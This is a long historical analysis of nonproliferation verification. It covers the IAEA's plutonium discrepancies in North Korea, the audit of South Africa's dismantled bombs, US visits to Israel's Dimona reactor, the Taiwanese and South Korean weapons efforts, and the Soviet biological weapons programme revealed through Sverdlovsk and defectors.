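The waste did not match the plutonium product either. Reprocessing does not change the proportions of plutonium's isotopes, so any plutonium left in the waste should have had the same composition as the product. The plutonium in the waste contained a different share of plutonium-240, which implied that some of it came from other fuel. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had received more radiation in the reactor than North Korea claimed, so each tonne would have held more plutonium.

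North Korea replied that the new waste had mixed with waste from a small experiment in 1975, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the differences, but not the measurements from the glove boxes. North Korea provided few operating records to support its account.

### Why the quantity stayed uncertain

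The samples showed dates and proportions, but not how much plutonium had passed through the plant. A swipe from a glove box can give the same isotope ratio whether workers handled 100 grams or 10 kilograms. In January 1993 inspectors told North Korea that they could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms", according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

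The inspectors considered two explanations. North Korea might have reprocessed extra fuel from a small Soviet-supplied research reactor, which would have yielded a few tens of grams at most. Or it might have secretly removed fuel from the larger reactor at Yongbyon, which could have yielded several kilograms.

To estimate the larger figure, Albright started from the isotopes in the samples, which implied about 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium in each tonne of fuel. The total therefore depended on how many tonnes North Korea had removed. The reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, long enough to unload about half the fuel with one machine, or perhaps all of it with two. Nobody outside North Korea knew how many machines it had. The table assumes that the plant recovered 90% of the plutonium in the two larger cases.

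| Assumption | Fuel reprocessed | Plutonium separated |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's declaration was true | About 0.45 tonnes, or 70 rods | 0.09 kilograms |
| It removed half the core in 1989 | 25 tonnes | About 6 kilograms |
| It removed the whole core in 1989 | 50 tonnes | About 13 kilograms |

The highest estimate is more than a hundred times the lowest, and only the higher estimates would give North Korea enough plutonium for a bomb. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear group, a former official at a reprocessing plant defected to South Korea in May 1994 and said that North Korea had secretly extracted 12 kilograms. His figure fits the top of the range. But the CIA's view that North Korea might have enough for one or two bombs had already leaked, so he may not have been an independent source.

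### The buried building

The missing waste could have narrowed the estimate, because reprocessing more fuel produces more waste. American satellite photographs taken over many years showed two places near the Radiochemical Laboratory where North Korea might have stored it.

One was an outdoor site with a distinctive pattern of round and square holes in a concrete structure. It resembled the waste site beside Iraq's Soviet-supplied reactor. Later pictures showed the North Korean site covered with earth and planted with trees. The waste site that North Korea had declared nearby was new and hardly used.

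The other was a building about 50 meters long. Early photographs showed two stories, and trenches that suggested pipes ran to the building from the laboratory. Later photographs showed that workers had piled earth around the lower story, turning it into a basement. Inspectors visited in September 1992 and saw only a single-story structure under military control. They had no equipment for finding a hidden basement. An American official told Albright that North Korea had camouflaged both sites shortly before inspections began, which makes an innocent explanation much less likely.

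When the IAEA asked to take samples, North Korea said that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on another country's intelligence. The IAEA answered that military sites were not exempt and that the mismatches in its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration. These measurements gave the agency an independent reason to follow up on the satellite images.

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of both places. His staff showed the photographs to the IAEA's board, which backed him on 25 February. Rich Hooper, who later managed the IAEA's reform program, told PNNL that the use of the photographs mattered more than the board's support, because the agency already had the right to request such an inspection. Until then, the board had held that the agency should not use information that only some states could supply.

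North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. The board found it in breach on 1 April, and in May the Security Council voted to "invite" it to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, but still kept inspectors away from the two sites.

Inspectors could also have used the reactor core to settle the amount. In spring 1994 North Korea prepared to replace about 7,700 fuel rods, and the IAEA wanted to set aside a few hundred from known positions. Measuring them would have helped show whether they had been there since 1986, as North Korea claimed, or had replaced fuel removed in 1989. North Korea offered to let inspectors choose rods only after they had gone into the storage pond, when nobody could tell their original positions in the core. It then unloaded the reactor around the clock, using a new machine that Western intelligence reportedly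 had not known about. By 2 June the IAEA had lost its chance to select the rods it needed.

That October, the United States negotiated a compromise called the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA supervision in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Fischer calculated that inspectors would have to wait at least five to seven years for access to the waste sites. In his view, the United States had decided to accept uncertainty about the old plutonium as long as North Korea made no more. This was reasonable because the fuel unloaded in 1994 held about 25 kilograms of plutonium, probably at least twice as much as North Korea could already have separated.

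The deal collapsed before inspectors could sample the waste sites. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals from the stored fuel and expelled the inspectors, as the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, reported at the time. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

### The hall of centrifuges

The crisis of 2002 began in October, when American officials accused North Korea of having a secret uranium enrichment program. The following month, the CIA told Congress that North Korea had begun seeking centrifuge materials in large quantities in 2001 and had obtained equipment for feeding uranium gas into centrifuges and drawing it off. North Korea had probably also received some centrifuges from Khan's network.

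These purchases were good evidence that North Korea wanted to enrich uranium, but weak evidence of how far it had got. In 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies had only medium confidence that the program still existed. After the mistake over Iraq's aluminum tubes, they had reason to be careful about concluding from purchases alone that a plant existed.

North Korea itself publicly admitted to an enrichment program in 2009, and on 12 November 2010 it showed a plant to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes his visit to a new building at the site where the country made its reactor fuel. He saw 2,000 centrifuges there, which his hosts said were making low enriched uranium. He had expected a "couple of dozen", according to Arms Control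 Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*. In slides for a talk that month, *Return trip to North Korea* (2010), he quoted an official as complaining, "No one believed us when we announced this in 2009".

Under the National Research Council's assumptions, 2,000 centrifuges rearranged to make bomb material could produce about two significant quantities a year. The tip-off had come from purchases at least eight years before Hecker's visit, and he saw the plant only because North Korea chose to show it to him.

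Outsiders now know of more plants. In September 2026 the IAEA said that North Korea had built a new one at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges), and had begun operating an enlarged annex at Kangson, near the capital (The Korea Times, *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, 2026). In November the agency reported an extension to the original Yongbyon plant. The extension's exterior was complete by late October, after about six weeks of work (The Korea Times, *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, 2026). Journalists had found this extension first (Zwirko, *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*, 2026).

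The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, so it relied on satellite images and photographs published by the country's state media. Analysts can follow the program's expansion by satellite because they already know which sites to watch and because North Korea now advertises the program. The images show the size of a building, but not how many machines are running or what they produce. There may also be plants that nobody has found.

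### Why measurement caught only the plutonium

Plutonium production leaves more evidence than centrifuge enrichment does, but in North Korea inspectors' access mattered at least as much. The country had declared the Radiochemical Laboratory and let inspectors take swipe samples from its equipment in 1992, and the samples exposed a false statement about the plant. They could not reveal a centrifuge hall that North Korea had never declared, and much of the enrichment program probably came later.

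The 1994 freeze did not close this gap. Inspectors could confirm that the reactor and reprocessing plant stood idle, but a centrifuge program needed neither. To find one, inspectors would first have needed someone to tell them where to take samples, as they did at Kalaye Electric in Iran.

Inspectors could find unexpected equipment even in declared buildings. In March 1994 they found a nearly finished second reprocessing line inside the Radiochemical Laboratory. North Korea had kept them from examining the building properly for about a year.

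### South Africa's six bombs

According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa began secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, at first for possible use in mining. In 1974 its prime minister approved a small weapons program. A pilot enrichment plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, made highly enriched uranium from 1978, and engineers finished the first device in November 1979. Ten years later the country had six bombs and the uranium for a seventh. All used the simple "gun" design, which fires one piece of uranium into another.

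The government stopped production in November 1989, and in February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered the bombs dismantled. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. Workers melted down the bomb uranium and returned the last of it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state nuclear company, on 6 September, ten days before safeguards took effect.

The treaty required South Africa to declare its nuclear material, but not to disclose that the material had once been in bombs. South Africa therefore submitted a list of its uranium and said nothing about the weapons. The head of the Atomic Energy Corporation later explained that the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

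In 1992, inspectors came close to discovering South Africa's secret nuclear weapons program. Acting on information they had received, they asked to see Vastrap, a site in the Kalahari Desert. They found a corrugated metal building that the air force said it used for storage and as a workshop. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives there. No tests had taken place, but South Africa had dug two shafts at the site in the 1970s to conduct them.

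The declared uranium was a better clue. Demetrius Perricos, who helped lead the inspections, told PNNL that South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed, and that the IAEA would have had to say so if the government had not spoken first. The agency did not draw that conclusion in its public report of September 1992, so it is hard to know how firmly the inspectors believed it then.

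De Klerk told parliament about the arsenal on 24 March 1993, roughly 19 years after the program was approved. The day before, officials had finished destroying most of the program's classified documents. The IAEA had to establish that the bombs were gone and that no uranium was missing.

### Rebuilding fifteen years of production

The inspectors had already begun with the enrichment plant, comparing the amount of uranium-235 that went in with the amount that came out. In their first calculation, the two amounts did not match. If more had gone in than came out, the missing uranium could in principle have been in hidden bombs.

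The most likely source of the discrepancy was the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. Managers had measured the enriched product carefully but were less careful with this byproduct, which was worth little money. There were about 370 tons of it, so an error of one hundredth of a percentage point in its average uranium-235 content would amount to 37 kilograms, more than a significant quantity.

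The team therefore calculated separately how much the plant could have made. South Africa had to keep records for only five years, but many of its files went back to the mid-1970s. These files showed which parts of the plant had run and when, what had gone in and come out, and, from 1980, how much electricity the plant had used. Hooper, who worked on the reconstruction, told PNNL that the team had to "recreate the operations, 15 years with hand calculators". Former managers and workers answered questions, and technical reports explained chemical losses specific to the plant.

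Records can be forged, so the inspectors took small samples of the documents and had them dated from their ink and other features. Laboratories in several countries, including the FBI's, agreed that the dates were right. The personal habits of the people who had filled in the logs over the years also persuaded Hooper, who thought nobody could have faked them.

Physical measurements then supported the calculations. The National Academies reported in 2005 that samples from the cylinders of depleted uranium contained substantially more uranium-235 than the accounts had recorded. This explained much of the apparent shortfall. Inspectors also tried to estimate the uranium in thousands of waste drums.

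A separate audit covered the bombs. Inspectors compared the uranium delivered to the weapon makers with the amount returned, and matched serial numbers on surviving parts with the logbooks for each bomb. Since South Africa wanted to protect its designs, Perricos could bring only one colleague into the vault that held the papers. He chose someone who had lived in a Dutch-speaking part of Belgium and could therefore follow the Afrikaans.

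In September 1993 the IAEA concluded that South Africa's declaration of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the pilot plant could have produced. The remaining uncertainty was less than 25 kilograms, or about 5% of the declared stock. That is at most one significant quantity, though probably too little for another South African bomb, because the country's gun-type design needed more uranium than other kinds.

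Some gaps remained. South Africa would not name the foreign suppliers of some of its uranium, and its weapon makers had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium they used. A discrepancy at a second enrichment plant was still unresolved, although that plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

### How much of the success came from cooperation?

By the autumn of 1992, the IAEA had found discrepancies in both countries that it could not explain. A discrepancy alone does not show whether a country is cheating or has kept poor records. In South Africa, the discrepancy shrank as inspectors obtained more records and measurements. In North Korea, it remained after further inspections, and the government refused the access that might have explained it. If South Africa had withheld its old records, inspectors would have known only that its accounts did not balance and that it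 had a large stock of bomb-grade uranium, and they might have suspected the country of cheating for years.

von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, three IAEA officials writing in the agency's journal in 1995, stressed that the work had required extensive cooperation over closed plants and old archives. But helpfulness alone would have been weak evidence. A state that had kept back 20 kilograms of uranium could have been just as polite and opened just as many doors. South Africa's cooperation was convincing because it gave inspectors several kinds of evidence that would have been hard to falsify together: dated logbooks, electricity figures and the uranium itself.

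South Africa also wanted outsiders to believe it. Its government had already decided to give up the bomb, so its case is weak evidence of how inspectors would fare against a state determined to keep one. Inspectors also had an unusually small program to check. According to the National Academies study, it might prove the smallest and shortest of any that produced a nuclear weapon, and the task would be much harder in the larger nuclear powers.

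Nobody could easily repeat the audit now. Inspectors and South African officials took truckloads of the weapons program's remaining papers into the desert and burned them to keep the bomb designs from spreading. Perricos's notes went into a safe at the IAEA, and he later said he had no idea what had become of them.

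## What happened when the suspect was an ally? Israel, Taiwan and South Korea

The United States discovered secret nuclear work in three countries that relied on its support. It identified Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1960, and in the 1970s it caught Taiwan and South Korea working toward a bomb. Both gave up under American pressure. But Israel assembled its first nuclear devices in 1967, a few weeks after visiting American scientists reported that Dimona had no plant for extracting plutonium.

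Israel never joined the NPT, which did not exist when it built Dimona, so it had no treaty duty to declare the site. But it repeatedly assured the United States that the work was peaceful. Taiwan joined the treaty in 1970 and South Korea in 1975.

### The "textile plant" in the Negev

France agreed in October 1957 to supply Israel with a large plutonium-producing reactor, and Israel began digging at Dimona, in the Negev Desert, within about a year. The historian Avner Cohen and William Burr of the National Security Archive, who have published many of the American documents on Dimona, recount these events in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (2015).

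American officials had early clues. In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission told the US embassy about plans for an "experimental" reactor. Analysts assumed he meant the small research reactor that an American company was building at Soreq. In June 1959 Norwegian officials told the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that Norway was selling Israel heavy water. A memo about the sale never got past middle-ranking staff, and the CIA did not see it until December 1960.

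The first clear tip-off came in late July 1960, when an employee of the company working at Soreq told American diplomats that, according to an Israeli oil executive, French engineers were building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba. The embassy reported this on 2 August, but Washington did not send out detailed questions until 19 October, and it marked them as routine. In September the American ambassador had noticed a large construction site from a helicopter and asked what it was. His host, a treasury official named Addy Cohen, made up an answer on the spot and said it was a textile plant.

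That autumn American and British military attachés photographed the site, and their pictures clearly showed a reactor dome. Henry Gomberg, an American professor of nuclear engineering, returned from a visit to Israel convinced that it had a large secret project. Someone at a research institute had let slip in front of him that staff there expected to work with grams of plutonium. On 8 December the US intelligence agencies reported that Israel was building a reactor complex and that plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose".

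By then construction had been under way for about two years. An official review in January 1961 concluded that the agencies could have understood the project at least a year earlier from information they already had, and blamed poor sharing of reports and weak follow-up. The CIA's station chief in Tel Aviv in the mid-1960s believed that colleagues sympathetic to Israel had held information back. A former CIA photo analyst recalled that President Eisenhower saw aerial pictures of the excavation in 1958 and did not react. The lost memo and the "routine" label look more like carelessness, but many records are still secret. Cohen and Burr think the delay may have saved the project, because in 1958 or 1959 the United States could have pressed France and Norway to stop supplying it.

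The agencies also had an early answer to the harder question of whether Israel would be able to reprocess the reactor's fuel. On 2 December 1960, a committee of American nuclear intelligence experts reported that the Israeli project included a reprocessing plant. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes this as the only known American intelligence report to have said so outright. Later estimates treated the matter as unsettled until the late 1960s, and nobody has explained why.

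### Guests, not inspectors

Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament in December 1960 that the Dimona reactor was for peaceful research. The new American president, John F. Kennedy, wanted scientists to check, but Israel delayed their visit for months, citing a political crisis and religious holidays. Ben-Gurion agreed to the visit in the spring of 1961 because he wanted a meeting with Kennedy. Israel insisted that the visit be secret and include no scientist from a neutral country. These conditions worried Kennedy, but the State Department preferred them to no visit, according to a summary of Battle (1961), *American Scientists' Visit to Israel's Dimona Reactor*.

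Two AEC scientists toured Dimona on 20 May 1961, escorted by its director, Manes Pratt. They reported that the reactor was of the "peaceful character previously described". The National Security Archive notes that the foreign minister, Golda Meir, had opposed the visit, apparently because she worried about the consequences of misleading the scientists.

American officials considered the second visit, an improvised one in September 1962, a fiasco. Kennedy then demanded regular visits. In the summer of 1963 he asked Israel's new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, for two a year and warned that American support could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about Dimona. Eshkol took more than six weeks to reply, then agreed to visits in principle without committing to a schedule. The United States got one visit a year from 1964 to 1969, according to the National Security Archive.

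Israel had weeks of warning before each visit. It invited the 1964 team about five weeks ahead. Eshkol first tried to postpone the next visit by more than a year, then chose a date almost eight weeks away. *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*, an article that the Saudi-owned magazine Al Majalla based on newly released documents, says that Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each team.

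Before the 1965 visit, the State Department asked for what it knew a proper inspection would need: two full days on site, full access to the buildings and operating records, independent measurements of what the reactor had produced, and a check on any plutonium. Eshkol refused all of this. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), a copy of another collection by the two historians, quotes his demand that the visitors come as "invited guests of Israel and not 'inspectors'". The United States accepted his terms. Three experts spent ten hours at Dimona on a Saturday, and their hosts ended the tour before the experts had seen inside every building. When the experts asked about uranium bought abroad, the Israelis said the subject was outside the scope of the visit.

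### Six stories underground

The visitors were looking for a reprocessing plant that lay beneath them, underground and six stories deep. The French company Saint-Gobain had designed and supplied it, and builders finished it in about 1965. In September 1963 Eshkol had told senior ministers that he feared the Americans would find it. The table compares some of the visitors' reports with what Israel was doing at the time.

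| Visit | What the visitors reported | What Israel was doing |
|---|---|---|
| January 1964 | They had probably seen every significant facility. A first device would take two or three years from a decision to build it. | The reactor had started up, and the reprocessing plant was under construction |
| January 1965 | There was "no near-term possibility" of a weapons program | Finishing the reprocessing plant |
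| 1966 | They saw no sign of reprocessing, but there was a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made 3 kilograms of plutonium | Starting to separate plutonium |
| April 1967 | No reprocessing plant existed or was being built | Separating plutonium. It assembled two or three devices about a month later. |

The visitors believed a cover story that was partly true. Pratt told them Dimona was a training center for a future nuclear power industry. In 1965 he said its budget and research plans were on hold, and the center had in fact slowed some of its civilian work. The American journalist Seymour Hersh later reported, citing anonymous Israelis, that the hosts also showed visitors a fake control room with false readings. In *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (2021), Cohen and Burr fault the AEC scientists for not asking why a small country with no approved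 plan for nuclear power needed such a large "interim" project.

The scientists' reports strongly influenced what Washington believed. American analysts assumed that Israel would need a new political decision to build a reprocessing plant, that construction would then take about two years, and that the United States would probably notice. But the plant had been in the design from the start, so Israel had already made the decision the analysts were watching for. A few officials had doubts. Robert Webber, a physicist at the embassy in Tel Aviv, was sure that Israel meant to build weapons and thought the AEC teams were badly mistaken, but he did not know about the plant either.

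In February 1967 several Israelis told the U.S. embassy that Israel had finished a reprocessing plant at Dimona, or was about to, and was running the reactor at full capacity. They said the country was six to eight weeks from a bomb. The State Department's intelligence staff found some of this plausible and asked the next inspection team to look into it. Nobody knows whether the team that visited Dimona in April saw the staff's report, but the team stated flatly that there was no such plant. The informants were close to right, since Israel assembled its first devices on the eve of the war that June.

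The State Department's rejected terms might have made a difference, because specialists could have used operating records and measurements of the fuel to estimate how hard the reactor had been running and how much fuel had left it. They would then have had an amount of plutonium for Israel to account for, as the IAEA later had in North Korea. A tour of the buildings Israel chose to show was very unlikely to reveal a hidden one. Cohen and Burr think that an American government willing to press hard for an inspection on the State Department's terms would have had "a fighting chance" of seeing through the deception.

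The public learned about the underground plant only in 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, described it to the London *Sunday Times*. Francis Perrin, who ran France's atomic energy commission when it made the deal, confirmed that Dimona had been a weapons project from the beginning.

### How the visits ended

American officials changed their minds in 1968 and 1969. The intelligence that persuaded them is still secret, but *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) points to large uranium purchases, preparations to deploy a nuclear-capable missile, and air force exercises that seemed to involve nuclear weapons.

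In November 1968, Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official, was negotiating the sale of Phantom fighter jets with Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin. Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East, which Warnke took to mean that it would not possess them. Rabin said that a country introduced a weapon only by testing it or announcing it. Warnke later told Cohen that this was when he realized Israel already had the bomb.

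Richard Nixon became president two months later, and his officials debated what to do. The Pentagon wanted to press Israel hard. In a July 1969 memo, later published by the National Security Archive, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard warned that doing nothing "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". The obvious leverage was the jets, which Israel badly wanted and had not yet received, but Nixon refused to use it. His national security adviser Henry Kissinger had written that public knowledge of an Israeli bomb was "almost as dangerous as possession itself".

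That same month the last American team went to Dimona. The Israelis restricted the team so tightly that it could not fully examine the site, and Meir, by then prime minister, refused a request for another visit. The AEC's scientists complained that their own government was not prepared to support a real inspection.

Nixon met Meir alone on 26 September 1969. No record of what they said has surfaced, but historians have inferred from later events that Israel agreed not to test a weapon or announce that it had one, and that the United States agreed to stop pressing it. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the NPT, and the White House then ended the American visits to Dimona. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) shows that the White House did not tell the officials who arranged the visits. In June 1970 a State Department officer was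 still trying to schedule the next one.

### Taiwan and the engineer who talked

Taiwan's government began planning for a bomb after China tested one in 1964. Canada sold it a 40-megawatt research reactor of the same type that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. By the National Research Council's ratio of heat to plutonium, a reactor of that size could make more than one significant quantity of plutonium a year. Taiwan's reactor started up in 1973 at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which worked closely with the military. The IAEA kept inspecting Taiwan's nuclear sites after the country lost its seat at the United Nations.

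The institute also built a small reprocessing laboratory and looked abroad for a larger plant. In September 1976, under American pressure, Taiwan promised not to reprocess fuel. American experts who visited soon afterward were not satisfied. In 1977 the United States made Taiwan shut the reactor temporarily, dismantle the reprocessing equipment and accept closer supervision. The United States could insist because Taiwan depended on it for weapons, protection against China and fuel for its new nuclear power stations.

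Taiwan resumed the work in the 1980s. It seems to have wanted the ability to build a bomb quickly in a crisis, so its scientists worked on weapon design and started on a new facility that could separate plutonium. Inspectors checking declared material had little chance of learning about the design work.

The CIA learned about it from Chang Hsien-yi, a military engineer who rose to be the institute's deputy director. The agency had first approached him when he was a student in the United States, and he began working for it in the early 1980s. Chang has said he feared a Taiwanese bomb would provoke a war with China, but many people in Taiwan consider him a traitor.

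In January 1988 the CIA brought Chang and his family to the United States. A few days later Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, died, and the Americans confronted his successor, Lee Teng-hui. Taiwan agreed to close the reactor for good, return its heavy water to the United States and dismantle the new separation facility. The CIA had already been receiving Chang's reports for years, but once he was safely out of Taiwan, the Americans could use what he knew without endangering him and make specific demands that general suspicion would not have supported.

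### South Korea's French plant

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a weapons program in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. Park's officials negotiated to buy a reprocessing plant from France and a research reactor from Canada. The French supplier, SGN, had grown out of Saint-Gobain's nuclear business, which had equipped Dimona. By most accounts the South Korean plant could have separated about 20 kilograms of plutonium a year.

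South Korea needed foreign suppliers, so it could not keep its plans secret for long. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and Western governments began to examine such sales more closely. By the end of that year, before South Korea had built any plant it would need to hide, the American embassy in Seoul had concluded that the country was in the early stages of developing a bomb.

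The United States urged France and Canada to hold back on sales to South Korea, and threatened to withhold financing for the country's second nuclear power station. The US ambassador warned that the whole security relationship was at risk. Park's government canceled the French plant in January 1976. Some weapons research continued more quietly, but Park had suspended most of it by the end of 1976, according to a declassified 1978 CIA assessment.

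### Less than a gram

South Korean scientists did some further work that nobody reported. In February 2004 South Korea brought the Additional Protocol into force, which meant declaring more of its research. That August it told the IAEA that scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000, and it later disclosed older experiments as well. The IAEA's report that November gave the quantities:

| Experiment | Amount | Share of a significant quantity |
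|---|---|---|
| Plutonium separation, 1982 | About 0.7 grams of plutonium | Less than a ten-thousandth |
| Laser enrichment, 2000 | About 200 milligrams of uranium, averaging 10% uranium-235 and reaching 77% | Less than a millionth |

In the 1980s scientists had also made about 150 kilograms of natural uranium metal without declaring it, and they used a little of it in the laser work.

The government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge. It also presented the disclosures as voluntary, which is only partly true. In 1997 inspectors had taken swipe samples near the reactor in Seoul where the plutonium experiment began, and laboratories had found traces of plutonium that South Korea could not easily explain. Inspectors had also been asking about its laser research. The plutonium experiment went undetected for 15 years, and establishing what had happened took another seven.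 South Korea admitted the laser experiments after only four years.

The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer South Korea to the Security Council. Iran, which was under investigation at the same time, called this a double standard. The complaint had some merit, because both countries had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without reporting it. But Iran had spent 18 years building a centrifuge industry and had repeatedly changed its story, whereas the IAEA found no sign that South Korea's experiments had continued. South Korea's alliance with the United States probably also helped it avoid referral.

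### Why did pressure work on only two of them?

American visitors had better access to Dimona than to most suspected weapons sites, but that access helped little because Israel decided what they saw. In Taiwan, the Americans had a source near the top of the institute as well as inspectors. In South Korea, they could learn most of what they needed from the countries selling the equipment. They had been unable to do this with Israel because France kept its part of the deal secret. In November 1960, a French atomic energy official flatly denied that his commission was helping Israel build a power reactor.

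The United States also had less to threaten Israel with. It had no defense treaty with Israel and no troops there, and for most of the 1960s Israel bought its main weapons from France. Taiwan and South Korea both had American defense treaties when they first gave in to American pressure, and both were building their electricity supply around American nuclear technology and fuel. For either of them, a bomb would not have been worth the loss of American protection. Israel had no such protection to lose, and its leaders saw the bomb as a safeguard against destruction.

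This does not fully explain the outcome, because by 1969 the Phantom jets gave the United States leverage, and Nixon chose not to use it. Pressing Israel would have hurt him at home, where Israel had strong political support. American officials also feared that a Taiwanese bomb might start a war with China and that a South Korean one could draw American troops into a nuclear conflict. Nixon and Kissinger thought they could tolerate an Israeli bomb if it stayed secret.

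Timing also mattered. The Americans stopped South Korea before it had received the French plant, and Taiwan before it had separated enough plutonium for a bomb, so they were asking each government to give up something it did not yet have. Kennedy and Johnson pressed Israel for better access while its reprocessing plant was still unfinished, but neither knew the plant existed. By the time officials were confident enough to propose serious pressure, Israel had probably had the bomb for two years. The State Department told Nixon, in a paper for his meeting with Meir, that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb".

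## Why did it take defectors to reveal the Soviet biological weapons program?

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons program in history while it was a party to the treaty that banned such weapons. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and the treaty took effect in March 1975. The treaty forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but it provides for no inspections. Britain had proposed on-site checks and a ban on weapons research, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both when they negotiated the final text.

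By then the Soviet leadership had decided to cheat. At the end of 1971 the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of a program that dated from 1928, according to Milton Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. In 2012 Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas had published a long history of the program, based on interviews with former weapons scientists and on Central Committee papers. Western governments suspected for years that the Soviet Union was cheating, but they confronted its leaders with a detailed accusation only after a Soviet institute director defected to Britain in October 1989.

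### Biopreparat

Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1973, officially to develop drugs and vaccines. It had five main research institutes, about 40 other sites and 30,000 to 40,000 employees. The defense, agriculture and health ministries ran other laboratories and plants. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, a US Air Force journal, puts the whole program's workforce at 65,000.

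The Soviet government kept plants ready for wartime production, so the program did not depend on large stockpiles. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight of these plants. Together they could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. In peacetime they could stand idle or make ordinary products.

The cover story worked well because it was partly true. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics in favor of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected chemist, stressed the military uses of genetic engineering to persuade the leadership to fund it. Several former weapons scientists thought he cared little about weapons and mainly wanted money and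 influence. In 1974 the government also ordered the development of biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry, which provided an innocent explanation for the new buildings. About 15% of the work at Biopreparat's institutes was civilian, according to University of Maryland slides (2013) on the 2012 book.

Satellites could show analysts new laboratories and factories, but not what they were for. Nearly all the suspicious features that Western inspectors later found were indoors: hardened production areas, chambers for testing germs as aerosols, and space for machines to fill weapons. The open-air test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea was easier to see, but it did not prove a violation, because the Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive research and the United States kept outdoor test grids in Utah.

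A civilian label also helped hide work from inspectors. In PBS Frontline's interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, the former British defense intelligence officer pointed out that managers could refuse to show a room by calling the work commercially secret.

### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. The spores had escaped from a military plant in the city that mass-produced germs for weapons, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

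The type of illness was an early clue. Anthrax from bad meat usually attacks the gut, while inhaled spores cause a deadlier disease in the chest. Time's *New report on germ research* noted that the reported symptoms strongly resembled the inhaled form. According to the National Security Archive, after stories about an explosion at a secret installation appeared in the Western press, American analysts reexamined satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979 and found possible support for the stories. They had apparently missed the significance of this evidence when they collected it.

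American agencies disagreed about how much the accident proved. In 1980, an interagency committee wrote in the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* that there was a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons program. The State Department agreed that the accident had involved stocks of a biological weapon, but found too little evidence to conclude that the plant was still producing the weapon. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested to Moscow six or seven times. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the convention and destroying détente.

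Many Western scientists doubted the American case. The CIA had consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, about the outbreak, and he considered the Soviet explanation of contaminated meat plausible. He still thought so in 1988, when a Soviet delegation that included Pyotr Burgasov, a general and former health official, presented it in the United States.

The skeptics had some good reasons. Anthrax killed 3,500 animals on Soviet farms in 1960, even after a mass vaccination campaign. The Reagan administration was also accusing the Soviet Union of supplying a fungal poison, "yellow rain", for use in Southeast Asia. Meselson argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas later concluded that the Soviet program had never produced such poisons. A scientist who had seen the government get yellow rain wrong might well distrust its accusation about anthrax.

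Meselson could test the meat story only after the Soviet Union collapsed. He and a team of American and Russian researchers interviewed survivors and relatives and mapped where each victim had lived and worked. Local pathologists had kept tissue samples, which showed that victims had inhaled the spores. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military plant to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would have caused cases wherever people bought or ate it, including upwind of the plant.

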